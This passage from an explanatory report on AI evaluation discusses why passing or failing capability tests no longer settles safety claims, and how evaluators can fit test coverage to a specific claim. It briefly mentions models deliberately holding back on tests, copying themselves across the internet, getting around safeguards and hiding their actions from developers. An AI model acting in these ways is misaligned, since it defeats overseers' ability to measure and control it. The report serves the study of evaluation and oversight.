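None of the 19 studies generalised well to real use. Uuk and colleagues suggest that responsible researchers may never do much better for the most dangerous properties. For example, the most realistic way to test whether a model would copy itself across the internet is to let it try, which would be dangerous.

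### Why tests no longer rule out dangerous abilities

Developers could once argue that a model was safe because it failed tests of dangerous abilities. For example, a model that could not find a simple flaw in a program was unlikely to carry out a sophisticated cyberattack by itself. This argument fails once a model passes nearly every test, because the results no longer show an upper limit on what it can do.

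In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 did so well on Anthropic's tests of AI research ability that the company could no longer use them to rule out the next level of risk. Anthropic instead asked 16 of its researchers whether the model could fully automate the job of an entry-level, remote researcher, and they said no. People who use a model every day may notice weaknesses that a test would miss. But outsiders cannot repeat the survey, and the respondents work for the company that wants to release the model.

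A failed test is also less reassuring than it used to be. The model may have had a poor harness or too little compute, or it may have recognised the test and held back. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that performance depends heavily on the chosen examples and prompts, which makes it hard to show with high confidence that a system cannot do a dangerous task.

Anthropic's safety policy also has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI development, and either observed or expected progress can meet it. In an amended securities filing of November 2026, Anthropic reported that it had met the threshold, based on the abilities it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed in current models. A test of today's model cannot give such early warning, and a company that waits for a clear result may have little time to prepare. However,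 a forecast is harder for outsiders to check than a score, especially when much of the evidence is inside the company.

A developer can also claim that safeguards would stop a model, rather than that the model is incapable. Uuk and colleagues point out that strong enough safety measures might still let people control a misaligned system. Testers would then have to cover the ways around the safeguards, and that list is also open-ended. But developers control some of the conditions. For example, a model with no network connection cannot copy itself over a network, however capable it is. Prandi and colleagues advise regulators to combine benchmark scores with other evidence, such as deliberate attacks on the system and monitoring while it runs.

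### Coverage fitted to one claim

Salaudeen and colleagues recommend that evaluators write down the claim before deciding what to test. Evaluators then ask whether the claim is about something directly measurable, such as accuracy on textbook questions, or about an abstract ability such as reasoning. Next, they compare the claim with what the test measured. The wider the gap, the more evidence they need.

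Suppose an insurer will use an AI system to write letters about small home-insurance claims only if fewer than 2% of the letters need correcting. The insurer can list last year's claims, draw 150 at random and have its staff check the system's letters. If all 150 are correct, the insurer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 2%. If staff plan from the start to allow one faulty letter, they need to check 236. Checking these letters is far less work than testing the system on every kind of insurance, and the result is more useful to the insurer than a high score on a general benchmark.

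The result applies only to the claims the insurer sampled, so staff would have to test again if a flood brought in kinds of damage that were rare last year. A general-purpose system has too many uses for anyone to test each one this way. Salaudeen and colleagues recognise this problem, so they want evaluators to work out which conclusions existing tests can already support. For example, an Olympiad score may be good evidence about contest mathematics even if it is poor evidence of general reasoning.

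Evaluators can also disagree about how wide a gap is. Uuk and colleagues used the framework to rate studies of situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, and judged the property "weakly implausible". Stricter scoring would have made it "highly implausible", and more generous scoring could have made it "weakly plausible". The verdict depended on which flaws the raters thought called for caution and which they thought made a study insufficient.

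This approach also depends on someone stating the claim. An insurer has good reason to ask whether its letters are correct, but it is unlikely to ask whether the same model could hide its actions from its developer. A regulator has to raise that question and decide how much doubt to accept in the answer.
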